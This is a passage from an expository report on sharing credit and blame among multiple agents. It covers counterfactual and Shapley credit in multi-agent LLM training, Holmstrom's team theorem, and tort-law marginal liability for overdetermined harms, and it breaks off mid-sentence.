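*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to wonderful-life utility with a null baseline. A "Thinker" writes out its reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, so it gets no credit on a problem the Solver would have got right anyway. The Solver's credit can't be calculated the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so it is a mixture of the team's score and the score the Solver gets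 alone.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for the four models in the main comparison. The other results were mixed. On a set of competition problems, one model's score rose from 20% to 35%, while another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. A fifth model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. The counterfactual runs also used extra computation, so even the small gains don't come from a like-for-like comparison.

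Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output from the shared reward leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. The baseline can help only by reducing noise, and a poor one can add noise. In their experiments, several agents answered a question and a router picked one answer. With nine agents, leave-one-out credit (the team's score minus its expected score without that agent) learned faster than the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, no method was clearly better. This fits the older finding that the shared reward gets worse as groups grow.

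Ben-Gal and Tong also show the problem with rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picks. If the router picks agent 1 in 80% of cases and both agents have the right answer, agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8. But its leave-one-out credit is 0, like the rovers', because removing it would change nothing.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use something closer to aristocrat utility. They return to one point in the team's conversation, have the same agent write several alternative messages, let the rest of the team finish the task after each, and compare each message's average score with that of the others. This gives an unbiased estimate as long as the record contains everything the later agents rely on. With four reruns per message, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking from 16 reruns. Two 16-rerun rankings had a correlation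 of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict each message's value reached 0.29. When used to train a two-agent team, their method scored 82.8% on MATH500 against 74.5% for a shared reward, averaged over five runs each, though the two tied on an easier set of problems.

Chen and colleagues object to deleting an agent altogether, as Li and colleagues do, because the remaining agents then have to work from a text they would not normally see. By Chen and colleagues' own analysis, though, deletion shifts the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount, so the ranking of those messages doesn't change, just as the baseline didn't change the factory's best action. The shift does make comparisons of credit between agents unreliable, which matters if the credit is used to decide who owes more.

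Chen and colleagues' method is harder to apply to long conversations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the method needs more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows. A single message in a long conversation may also have little effect to measure. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative opening messages twice, using separate reruns, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for a chain of two agents but 0.01 for a chain of ten. The second correlation was so low mainly because the opening message in the long chain hardly affected the final score.

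Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the extra scoring by fitting a simple model to the scores the team has already received. They use it to estimate a version of aristocrat utility extended to agents that act in sequence. In one test, four small language models answered science questions together and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. With this method, their reward averaged 0.72 over training, compared with 0.66 for a shared reward and 0.56 for Chen and colleagues' method. The low result for Chen and colleagues' method is a good reason not to rank these methods by their inventors' own experiments. On a coding task, Deshmukh and colleagues' method averaged 0.95 against 0.87 for the shared reward, but 81% of that gain came from one of the ten problems.

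The simplest form of Deshmukh and colleagues' model assumes that the agents' contributions add up, so it can't represent redundant or jointly necessary contributions. In a two-agent game where only the combination of actions mattered, agents learned less well with this form than with the shared reward. They learned better with the model than with the shared reward once Deshmukh and colleagues added a term for each pair of actions.

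Other papers, such as *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), use the Shapley value to divide the team's score among its members. In the second paper, an agent that makes the team worse can receive a negative share. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley credit for teams that pool their findings into one list, so two members who report the same true finding split the credit for it.

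It is still unclear whether leave-one-out or Shapley credit trains better teams. In their main experiments, Li, Chen, Deshmukh and their colleagues compare forms of counterfactual credit with each other, with shared rewards and with trained predictors, but not with Shapley credit. Li and colleagues prefer leave-one-out mainly because it takes less computation.

In Ben-Gal and Tong's theory, if absent agents are deleted, only the leave-one-out difference is guaranteed to train an agent towards the team's total. A Shapley value also includes what the agent would add to smaller groups that never worked together. Each of the two rovers has a Shapley value of 5 while they share the target worth 10. A rover that left for the target worth 4 would drop to 4, so it would stay, even though leaving would raise the team's total by 4 (own calculation). The claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the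 Blame?* that Shapley credit rules out free-riding therefore looks too strong. Ben-Gal and Tong show that averaging over what absent agents usually produce, instead of deleting those agents, removes the problem.

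## What goes wrong when harm is divided into shares?

An agent that pays for only a share of a harm may skip a precaution that would have prevented more damage than it cost. Legal scholars call this the dilution of liability. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, illustrates it with two factories beside a lake.

Suppose two factories can each stop their own pollution with a filter that costs 6. Contamination would cost society 10, but it occurs only if both factories discharge, so a single filter prevents it. One factory should buy a filter, since 6 is less than 10. But if the factories split the harm equally, each owes 5 when both discharge, and neither will spend 6 to avoid paying 5.

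Under a marginal charge, each factory owes 10 when both discharge, because either could have prevented the whole harm. If the other factory is discharging, a filter costs 6 and avoids a charge of 10. If the other factory already has a filter, discharging does no harm and incurs no charge, so a second filter would waste 6. Exactly one factory buying a filter is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the efficient outcome (own calculation). No harm occurs in that equilibrium, so neither factory pays a charge.

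The charge doesn't determine which factory buys the filter, and each would prefer that the other buy it. If they can't communicate, they may end up in another equilibrium, where each buys a filter with probability 0.4. Both then discharge 36% of the time, and filters and harm together cost 8.4 on average. That is more than the 6 of the efficient outcome but less than the 10 under equal shares (own calculations).

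An unequal split could also work. If the first factory had to bear 7 of the 10, it would buy a filter. But a court would have to announce this beforehand and treat two identical factories differently. Equal shares fail in this example under negligence as well as strict liability, although in other cases shares can be enough under negligence. (Guttel and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite problem, excessive care, which can arise when both filters are needed.)

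### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

Now suppose that each unfiltered factory does 10 of damage and the damages add. Both factories should buy filters. If a court can see which factories discharged, shares work well, because each factory's share is the 10 it caused. But suppose the court can measure only the total damage to the lake.

When both factories have filters, the damage is 0. If one factory removes its filter, the damage is 10, and the court can't tell which factory did it. To deter both, the court must make each owe at least 6 more than before, or 12 in total. It has only 10 of damage to divide, so no division can deter both factories (own figures).

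Under the assumptions below, no way of dividing a team's output among its members makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. This general result comes from Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004), *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions and the proof. A team has at least two members, and each chooses how much effort to make. Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns. Members care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on total output, all of which goes to the members. Finally, it is efficient for every member to make some effort. The first lake doesn't meet this last condition because it needs only one filter, which is why an unequal split could work there.

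The reason is easiest to see when pay changes smoothly with output. At the efficient level of effort, a member's last bit of effort costs the member exactly what it adds to output, so the member will make that effort only if paid the entire addition. Every member's pay would therefore have to rise by 1 whenever output rose by 1. With n members, total pay would have to rise by n, but there is only 1 more to hand out.

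Border calls this a "fake proof" because a team could use a rule under which pay drops suddenly when output falls short. His full proof covers such rules and has the same structure as the second lake example. If output falls slightly short, any member could have caused it by slacking, saving effort worth about as much as the missing output. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by at least that much. The total cut for a team of n members is then about n times the missing output, which is more than a balanced budget allows.

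The loss can be large. Suppose a team has n members, and a member who makes effort x adds x to output at a personal cost of x²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per member. With equal shares, each member receives only 1/n of what they add, and so makes an effort of 1/n. In a team of ten, each member makes a tenth of the efficient effort (own calculation).

Efficient effort becomes possible again if the payments don't have to add up to the output. In Border's example, if the team reaches the efficient output, each member receives a bonus slightly larger than the cost of the efficient effort. Otherwise nobody receives anything. If everyone else is working, a member who slacks loses the whole bonus. The bonuses total less than the output, so the team gives up part of what it produces even when it succeeds. There may also be a bad equilibrium in which everyone slacks, because one member working alone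 can't earn the bonus.

Someone outside the team has to keep the surplus. Holmstrom sees this as a role for the principal, who hires the team. He suggests that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers therefore have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

With the second lake, the court could measure the total damage and charge each factory for all of it. If both discharged, each would owe 20, and a filter would cut a factory's bill by 10. This gives the same incentive as a marginal charge, because neither factory can change the 10 that the other causes. The court doesn't need to know who discharged. But it would collect 40 for a harm of 20. If it passes only 20 on to the victims, whoever keeps the rest gains from pollution and should therefore have no influence over the factories (own figures).

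The result also depends on agents' attitudes to risk. According to *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen 1987), giving up budget balance is not generally enough to achieve efficient effort when agents are risk-averse, but risk aversion can make efficient effort possible with a balanced budget. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when output is low, and it achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balancing contract.

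### Better results can bring more blame

Holmstrom's problem goes away if the court can see what each agent did, but shares can still give agents bad incentives. Triantafyllou and colleagues study rules for assigning blame when everyone's behaviour is known. They compare the team's result with the best it could have achieved, and treat the shortfall as the amount of blame to assign. They then consider four properties:

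- The blame adds up to the shortfall, which is budget balance.
- Two agents receive equal blame if they are interchangeable in every group.
- An agent receives no blame if including it would never increase what any group could have gained by changing its behaviour.
- If the others' behaviour stays the same, an agent never receives more blame for acting in a way that leaves the team as well off or better off.

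Triantafyllou and colleagues call the last property performance monotonicity and consider it important for encouraging good behaviour. Their Proposition 3 is that no rule has all four properties.

The proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0. Every other pair of actions earns 0.9. The second agent chooses 0, and the first chooses either 0 or 1.

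If the first agent chooses 0, the team falls short by 2. Either agent could have fixed this alone by switching to 2, so they are interchangeable, and the first two properties require a blame of 1 each. If the first agent chooses 1, the team earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does, and the shortfall is 1.1. The second agent's blame is then 0 by the third property, so the first agent must bear the whole 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it made the team better off.

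| | First agent chooses 0 | First agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame of first agent | 1 | 1.1 |
| Shapley blame of second agent | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal blame of first agent | 2 | 1.1 |
| Marginal blame of second agent | 2 | 0 |

An agent's marginal blame is how much it could have improved the result on its own (the marginal figures are this report's own calculations). The first agent's marginal blame falls by 0.9, the same amount the team gained. These two amounts are always equal under the marginal rule, as they were with difference rewards. The rule has all the properties except the first, and in the left-hand column it assigns 4 units of blame for a shortfall of 2.

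Under the Shapley value, an agent's blame also depends on whether the others could have fixed the problem. If the first agent chooses 1, the second can't fix anything, so the first can no longer share the blame with it. An agent that wants to minimize its Shapley blame would therefore choose 0, the worse action.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It takes the shortfall that each possible group could have avoided, divides it equally among the members who matter, and averages the results over all the groups. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, and better behaviour never raises an agent's blame as long as the set of agents who matter stays the same. In the example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73, but 0.37 of the shortfall is assigned to nobody (own calculation).

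An agent "matters" here if its change would make a difference to at least one group. Triantafyllou and colleagues call such an agent pivotal, using the word much more broadly than usual.

### An overseer and its driver

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules in two small simulated worlds. In the first, a gridworld, two agents control one figure that must cross an eight-by-eight grid to a goal. One agent, the driver, sometimes mistakes penalized squares for ordinary ones. The other, the overseer, can override the driver and make the right move. The penalty is 0.5 for entering the worst squares and 0.05 for each override.

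The overseer plans its overrides using an estimate of how often the driver makes the right move. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied this estimate. When it is correct, the overseer acts as well as it can given the driver, so a rule that rewards good behaviour should assign it the least blame there. Marginal contribution and average participation did so. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. (The Banzhaf index is similar to the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. With two agents the two are identical, so this is really one failure.)

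The failure comes from how the Shapley formula calculates the overseer's blame. Half of the blame depends on how much the overseer could have improved the result with the actual driver. The other half depends on how much its behaviour would have harmed the team's result if the driver had been perfect. With a perfect driver, every override wastes 0.05. The overseer can therefore lower the second half of its blame by overriding less often than the real, unreliable driver requires (own derivation), which is a worrying incentive for anyone whose job is to catch another agent's mistakes.

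### Four agents in formation

In the second world, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 move through a graph. At each step they choose between an upper and a lower level, and they succeed if the total weight of the agents choosing the lower level reaches a threshold. All four always choose the upper level, so they fail every time. Triantafyllou and colleagues used thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, which require at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, to switch levels.

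The weights and thresholds are enough to work out the total blame under each rule, as a percentage of the shortfall (own calculations, which agree with the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues report):

| Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
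| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

When a change by any one agent would prevent the failure, the agents' actions are jointly necessary for it, and marginal contribution assigns a total of four times the shortfall. When two or more agents must change to prevent the failure, it is overdetermined, and marginal contribution assigns no blame. The Shapley value always assigns the whole shortfall, while average participation assigns less of it as more coordination is needed. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame also encourages bad behaviour, and conclude that no single rule is best.

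The proof and the two tests establish which behaviour each rule favours, but not how agents would respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues did not train any agents on the blame they assigned. In the tests, they also knew exactly how each agent behaved, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### The case for shares

The most practical argument for shares is compensation. If both factories discharge into the first lake, equal shares raise exactly the 10 that the victims lost, while marginal charges raise 20. If there were ten factories and one filter were still enough, marginal charges would raise 100 for a harm of 10 (own calculation), which is hard to justify if the factories merely failed to agree on who should buy the filter. Marginal charges raise nothing from the two arsonists, so the owner of the house has to seek compensation elsewhere.

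Courts can protect victims without first settling each defendant's share. Under joint and several liability, as Friedenberg and Halpern explain, a victim can recover the full damages from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to take this as a sign that legal payments depend on more than blame than as a sign that each defendant is fully to blame under the law. The defendants still need a way to divide the payment among themselves, and marginal charges won't provide one unless they happen to add up to the full damages.

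Shapley shares also have an advantage when agents adjust to one another. Gopalakrishnan (2013) considers games in which agents choose among resources and divide the benefit created at each one. Both Shapley shares and marginal contributions guarantee that such a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Only weighted versions of the Shapley value both guarantee this in every such game and balance the budget. But an equilibrium can be inefficient, as in the first lake, where both factories discharge in equilibrium under equal shares.

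The fairness argument is the one that Friedenberg and Halpern develop. As with the 100 fishermen, they begin with the blame of the whole group. They measure how much a different course of action would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, and multiply this by

(N − extra cost of that course) / N,

where N determines how far cost counts as an excuse. The group's blame is the highest value of this product over everything it could have done.

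They then propose three conditions for dividing this blame. The shares must add up to the group's blame. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent contributes at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, and Csóka and Pintér also use this result to study how to divide financial risk.

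The third condition sounds like performance monotonicity, which the Shapley value lacks, but the third condition compares an agent's contribution to every group, including groups that never acted together. In the two-agent proof, the first agent's better action lowers its contribution from 2 to 1.1 when it stands alone, but raises it from 0 to 1.1 when it joins the second agent. Because these changes go in opposite directions, the condition doesn't determine whether the agent's blame should rise or fall (own calculation).

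Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the method with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. All the members agree the bill should pass, but five vote no for outside reasons. One of these five thinks each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thinks members could have pressured the whole committee, at a cost of 100 each. Each member who did so would have raised everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000. The table compares her with three other members who differ from her in one respect.

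| Member | Blame of the group | Blame of the member |
|---|---|---|
| First member, who votes no | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thinks pressure adds 3 points, not 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A member who could have changed her vote at less cost receives more blame. A member who thinks pressure is less effective also receives slightly more, even though the group receives less, because her own vote becomes more important. The member who voted yes still receives some blame because she could have helped to pressure the others. These results seem sensible, and a rule based only on the effect of each person's vote would miss most of them. But the figures depend on whose beliefs and costs one uses and on the choice of N, and Friedenberg and Halpern leave these choices open. They also don't examine whether expecting this kind of blame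 would make agents behave better.

The Shapley value does not satisfy a further fairness property that Triantafyllou and colleagues consider, under which no group may receive more blame than the shortfall it could have avoided. In the four-agent test with a threshold of 7, the agents with weights 1 and 2 each receive a twelfth of the blame, although together they could not have avoided any of the failure (own calculation).

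A more basic objection is that some blame may not be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a particular fraction of it. Cooper would probably reject requiring individual blame to add up to the group's blame. His objection applies less to damages than to blame, because the victims' loss is a sum of money that a court can divide even if responsibility for it has no natural parts.

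## Why do marginal charges fail to deter overdetermined harm?

Shares at least make the agents together pay for the whole harm. Under marginal charges, the two arsonists pay nothing, yet either would have owed the full value of the house if the other had not set a fire. Each arsonist's decision therefore depends on what they expect the other to do.

### The two-agent game

Suppose A and B each gain 30 from acting, and other people lose 100 whether one or both of them act. Each agent pays its marginal charge, with doing nothing as the baseline. The table shows what each agent is left with, and then the total for everyone, including the victims (own figures).

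| | B acts | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | A 30, B 30; total −40 | A −70, B 0; total −70 |
| A does nothing | A 0, B −70; total −70 | A 0, B 0; total 0 |

As in the earlier game with gains of 20 and a loss of 50, both acting and neither acting are Nash equilibria, because an agent would lose 30 by stopping alone and 70 by starting alone. Only the harmless outcome is efficient. The harmful equilibrium can persist even when the gains are tiny. If each agent gained 1 from acting, the two could go on doing 100 of harm for a combined gain of 2.

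An agent that is unsure about the other has to weigh both possibilities. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other acting. It pays only if it turns out to have acted alone, so its expected charge is 100 × (1 − p), and acting is worthwhile if

30 > 100 × (1 − p), which means p > 0.7.

So each agent acts if it is more than 70% sure that the other will, and the harm can happen simply because both expect it (own calculation).

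Marginal charges deter even less if A moves first and B can see what A did. Once A has acted, the harm will happen anyway, so B can join in, gain 30 and pay nothing. A can foresee that B will join in and that A's own charge will then also be zero, because the harm would have been the same without A. Both therefore act, and two farsighted agents no longer reach the efficient outcome (own derivation). Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, suggest that holding the first injurer liable is enough in such sequences, since a court generally measures an act against the state of affairs at the time. A would then owe 100 for acting and so stay out, and B would face the charge for acting alone.

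### Improvements that take two agents

A marginal charge can leave the total at −40 even though it aligns each agent's result with the total. As with difference rewards, when one agent changes its action, its own result changes by as much as the total does. If A alone stops, A's result and the total both fall by 30. Agents therefore won't settle on an outcome that one of them could improve alone. But getting from −40 to 0 means passing through −70, so no agent wants to stop first.

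*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) describes the same property in general terms. If agents receive their marginal contributions, the total is the game's "potential function", which means it rises and falls with the reward of whichever agent changes its action. The combination of actions with the highest total is always an equilibrium, because no agent can increase the total by changing its action alone. The best equilibrium is therefore as good as the best possible outcome, so the "price of stability", the ratio between the two, is one.

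*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) describes a procedure in which each agent in turn picks its best action given what the others are doing. For the games studied there, the procedure always reaches an equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, though not necessarily the best one. In the two-agent game, if both agents start out acting, neither changes its action. If only A starts out acting, the result depends on who goes first, because A would stop and B would join in (own calculation).

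Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study problems in which agents choose targets and a target counts once however many agents cover it, as with the two rovers. They use the "price of anarchy", which here is the total in the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the best possible total. Even if every agent's goal is to maximize the total, the worst equilibrium may reach only half of the best possible total.

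A small example (own figures) shows why. Targets X and Y are worth 10 each. Agent 1 can cover X or Y, and agent 2 can cover X or a worthless target. If agent 1 covers X and agent 2 covers the worthless target, the total value covered is 10. It stays at 10 if only agent 1 moves to Y or only agent 2 moves to X. It rises to 20 only if both move.

Paccagnan and Marden derive the exact guarantee for marginal contributions when benefits overlap. Suppose there are two agents, and a target produces 1 with one agent and w with both, where w lies between 1 and 2. Their formula then simplifies to a worst-case fraction of 1/(3 − w) of the optimal benefit (own simplification). The whole loss comes from the second agent adding less than the first. Every equilibrium is optimal if the second agent adds as much as the first (w = 2), but the fraction drops to one half if it adds nothing (w = 1).

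Other rules can have a better worst case, but their best case may be worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider rules that use only the value of a target and the number of agents at it. If such a rule always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium, it can guarantee at most half the optimal value in the worst equilibrium. The highest possible guarantee is about 63%, but under a rule that achieves it, even the best equilibrium may reach only 63%. For games about costs, *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) also finds a weak worst case for marginal contributions. In one example, the best available rule outperforms the Shapley value by a factor of 1.17 and marginal contributions by a factor of 1.45.

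### When both agents should act

If each agent's gain rises from 30 to 60 and the harm stays at 100, the total is 120 − 100 = +20 when both act, −40 when one acts, and 0 when neither does. The efficient outcome is now for both to act, and a zero charge allows it. Neither acting is still an equilibrium, since a lone actor would pay 100 for a gain of 60, but it is now the inefficient one (own calculations).

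Dillbary (2013) argues in *Tortfest* that an activity that deserves condemnation when one wrongdoer does it may become socially desirable when many do. If the damage stays constant, each additional participant adds a benefit and no further harm. Dillbary concludes that diluting liability, which most of the literature treats as a cause of bad accidents, can sometimes increase welfare.

In the two-agent game, the zero charge is a problem only if each agent gains less than 50, because then the harm of 100 exceeds their combined gain. A court can't tell from the damage whether this is the case, since the loss is 100 and both charges are zero whether the agents gained 30 each or 60 each.

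### Shavell's argument

The best-known defence of marginal charges in law starts from harms with a single human cause. *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 1980) formalized the idea that liability should cover only losses for which the defendant's conduct was a necessary condition. Ben-Shahar explains the reasoning with the 1918 American case *City of Piqua v. Morris*. The defendant had taken inadequate precautions against floods, but the flood was so severe that adequate precautions would also have failed. Precautions are worth their cost only when they reduce harm, so the chance of such a flood is no reason to build better defences.

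Making the defendant pay anyway wouldn't improve the defences, because better ones wouldn't have lowered the bill. But under strict liability, it could discourage the defendant from a worthwhile activity altogether. Shavell called the effect of such unlimited liability "crushing". In another of Ben-Shahar's examples, a car manufacturer that has to pay for accidents caused by bad roads may produce too few cars.

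As Lando and Schweizer recount, Shavell also showed that an efficient equilibrium always exists under the but-for test when several people can cause the harm, first for strict liability and then for negligence. If everyone else takes due care, an agent that doesn't is the only careless one and pays for all the harm its carelessness adds. Due care is efficient only if it costs less than that harm, so the agent prefers to take care. The same holds for the two arsonists. On this view, the zero charge is harmless because agents in the efficient equilibrium never do anything that would trigger it.

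In 1991 Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed a full system of marginal charges for joint wrongdoers. Ben-Shahar describes it as strict liability with a credit for the damage that would have occurred without the agent. If the charges add up to more than the victim's loss, the excess can go to the state as a fine. The rule could give joint wrongdoers the right incentives both for taking care and for deciding how much to engage in the activity. But when harm is overdetermined, the rule allows a careless equilibrium as well as a careful one.

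The legal scholar Richard Wright objected in 1985 that courts do impose liability when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm, and that Shavell's theory therefore fails both as a description and as a guide. Lando and Schweizer instead accept the economic approach but argue that Shavell's result shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and leaves open whether there is also a bad one.

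Unlike a flood, a second wrongdoer can respond to what courts charge. If a court excuses A because B would have caused the damage anyway, it has to excuse B for the same reason, and B may be careless only because it expects to be excused. An early American court made a similar distinction in *Cook v. Minneapolis*, where a negligently started fire and a fire of unknown origin destroyed a property. It held that the negligent party should pay in full if someone was responsible for the other fire, and nothing if the other fire was innocent. According to Lando and Schweizer, later courts have followed the first half of this rule, though not consistently, and have often imposed liability even when the other cause was innocent.

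In *Causation Actually*, Dillbary (2016) argues that broader tests of causation reduce care and lead to more accidents, and that the but-for test deserves a larger role. Lando and Schweizer summarize one of the arguments as saying that neither wrongdoer would have acted if the other hadn't, so each act is a but-for cause of the harm. They reply that people who act simultaneously can only guess what the other is doing. That seems right, but if B acts only after seeing A act, A's act brings about B's, and a court that considered how B would have acted without A could charge A the full 100.

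### Two polluters and a river

Lando and Schweizer use an example to show what Shavell's result leaves open. Two firms may pollute a river containing someone else's fish. Each fish is worth 1, and either firm can prevent its own pollution for 49.

| | B pollutes | B prevents pollution |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | 100 fish die | 70 fish die |
| A prevents pollution | 70 fish die | 0 fish die |

Prevention by both firms costs 98, which is less than the 100 fish that would otherwise die. But if both pollute, each firm's marginal charge is 100 − 70 = 30, and neither will spend 49 to avoid paying 30. The two charges total 60, so 40 of the harm goes uncharged. If one firm prevents its pollution, the other would owe 70 for polluting and would rather spend the 49. So there are again two equilibria, one where both firms prevent and one where both pollute, even though neither charge falls to zero.

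The example works for any prevention cost between 30 and 50. Below 30, each firm prevents its pollution whatever the other does, and above 50, it is efficient to let the fish die. The careless equilibrium wastes 38 at a prevention cost of 31, but only 2 at a cost of 49 (own calculations).

Lando and Schweizer's Proposition 1 gives the general result for two agents under a negligence rule where a careless agent pays only for the harm that its own due care would have avoided. An inefficient equilibrium is possible if harm is submodular, but every equilibrium is efficient if harm is supermodular.

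The proof compares three amounts: what the agents save by being careless, what they pay, and the extra harm, meaning the actual harm minus the harm under due care by both. In any equilibrium, each careless agent saves at least as much as it pays, since otherwise it would switch to due care. If harm is supermodular, the charges add up to at least the extra harm. Therefore

combined savings ≥ combined charges ≥ extra harm,

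and carelessness that saves at least as much as it destroys is not inefficient. If harm is submodular, the charges add up to less than the extra harm, and the last step fails. Lando and Schweizer can then choose costs of care for which each agent saves slightly more than it pays, although the savings together fall short of the extra harm. Nobody wants to stop, and everyone stopping would be an improvement. Whether real agents are in this position depends on their costs, which is why the proposition speaks only of a possible inefficiency.

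They also give numbers, in a discussion of what courts can measure, that illustrate the supermodular half. Two firms may each emit 10 units without being negligent, but A emits 15 and B emits 25. The harm is the square of total emissions, which is 1,600, against 400 if both had kept to 10. If only A had kept to 10, the harm would have been 1,225, so A's charge is 1,600 − 1,225 = 375. If only B had kept to 10, the harm would have been 625, so B's charge is 1,600 − 625 = 975. Together they owe 1,350 for an extra harm of 1,200. Exceeding the limit can't be worthwhile for both firms unless it saves them at least 1,350 in total (own calculation).

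The protection for supermodular harm depends on the negligence standard. Suppose two acts are jointly necessary for a harm of 100, and acting is worth 60 to A and 30 to B. Only A should act. But under marginal charges without a standard of care, B acting alone is also an equilibrium, because A would have to pay 100 to join in. The total is then 30 instead of 60. A negligence rule solves this by treating A's act as permissible, so A acts whatever B does, and B stays out (own example). For submodular harm, Lando and Schweizer state without proof that an inefficient equilibrium also exists under strict liability, as in the two-agent game with gains of 30.

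Changing the baseline doesn't reliably help either. Charges would often be higher if courts compared the actual harm with the harm that would have occurred if the agent had not taken part, instead of if the agent had taken due care. But Lando and Schweizer point out that even these charges could fall short of the extra harm. In the two-agent game, the baseline is already complete inactivity, and the charge is still zero.

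### When one mistake cancels another

Marginal charges can be negative. In another of Lando and Schweizer's cases, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. A careful nurse would have given the fatal drug, so the nurse's carelessness reduced the harm. The doctor's mistake made no difference because the patient never received the drug. With the loss of life valued at 10 and the loss of health at 1, the doctor's marginal charge is 1 − 1 = 0 and the nurse's is 1 − 10 = −9, or zero if courts don't pay people for lucky mistakes.

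Here the result also depends on how a court describes the loss. Lando and Schweizer change the river example so that there are three kinds of fish. Pollution by A alone would kill 70 fish of one kind, and pollution by B alone would kill 70 of another. When both firms pollute, the combined chemicals kill none of those fish but kill 100 of a third kind. The monetary losses are the same as before, so each firm's marginal charge is still 30. But neither firm alone would have killed any of the 100 fish that died, so a court that looked only at those fish could charge each firm 100. The harm function v is the same for both versions of the river because it records only the value lost.

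### Which equilibrium to expect

Agents won't necessarily end up in the bad equilibrium, but they have a reason to prefer it. Each polluter pays 30 in the careless equilibrium and 49 in the careful one, and in the two-agent game each agent is 30 better off if both act. But care is the safer choice for an agent that can't predict what the other will do. Lando and Schweizer write that the careless equilibrium may "Pareto-dominate" the careful one, meaning that both injurers prefer it, while the careful one is likely to "risk-dominate" it.

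If one of two identical agents thinks the other is 50% likely to act, it expects a marginal charge equal to its Shapley value, which is half the total harm. It will refrain if its gain is smaller than that, which is also the condition for neither acting to be better than both acting. In the river example, the expected charge at 50% is 50, just above the cost of prevention. A firm will pollute only if it is more than 52.5% sure that the other will, compared with 70% in the two-agent game (own calculations).

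Lando and Schweizer cite experiments on games of this kind that Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1990. In the first round, a majority chose the act that corresponds to carelessness, and behaviour moved towards the outcome that would be efficient here only over repeated rounds. This suggests that firms that share a river for years are more likely to reach the efficient outcome than agents that meet once.

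The careless equilibrium can also be less of a problem when harm depends on chance. Lando and Schweizer note that two careless agents will seldom cause harm at the same time if accidents are rare and the risks are not closely correlated. Suppose each careless agent starts a fire with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and either fire would destroy a house worth 100. If both are careless, A's carelessness makes a difference only when A's fire starts and B's doesn't, so A's expected marginal charge is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, compared with 10 if B is careful. When both are careless, their charges total 18 and the expected harm is 19, so this is an inefficient equilibrium only if carelessness is worth between 9 and 9.5 to each agent. If both fires would start on the same dry days and no others, each charge is zero again (own calculations).

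This makes the problem less serious for ordinary accidents than in the arsonist example. Lando and Schweizer think their model better fits nuisance cases, such as steady pollution, where the harm follows almost automatically from the acts.

### More agents and a threshold

With more than two agents, the charge can vanish even though no single act would have been enough to cause the harm, as with the three people pushing a car over a cliff. Suppose n agents can act, and a harm H occurs if at least T of them do. An agent that acts is pivotal only if exactly T − 1 of the others also act. Its expected marginal charge is therefore

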